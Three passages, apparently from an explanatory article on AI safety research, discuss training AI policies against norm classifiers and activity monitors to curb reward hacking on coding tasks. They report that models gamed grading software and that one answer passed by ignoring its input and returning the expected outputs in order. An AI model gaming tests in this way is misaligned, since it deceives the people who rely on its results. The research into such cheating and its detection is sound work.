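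The usual norm-classifier penalty, r − λ·f, is a form of reward shaping, so this result is encouraging for adversarial retraining. A classifier whose only input is the state has a further advantage, because training the policy cannot change the score of a given state. If developers use a classifier that takes the policy's internal activity as input, they should replay old counterexamples through the latest policy before they trust a round in which the agent finds no loopholes.

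The experiment doesn't contradict Google's result. Ustaomeroglu and Qu counted cheating by searching the final code for known exploits, so a fall in mentions could not have produced their figures. But the two studies used different models and training methods, and neither shows which difference mattered. The search could also have missed unfamiliar exploits. In a related test, the researchers used the monitor to adjust the model's activity as it wrote. This eliminated exploits of the grading software, but one answer still passed by ignoring its input and returning the expected outputs in order.

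The models rarely cheated on new problems, which shows that they had learned more than which particular answers to avoid. But the new problems offered the same opportunities to cheat as the old ones, so the result doesn't show that the models had learned not to cheat in general. A stronger test would check whether the policy avoids a kind of violation that the classifier had never penalised, for example whether a policy trained only against theft lies when it has the chance.
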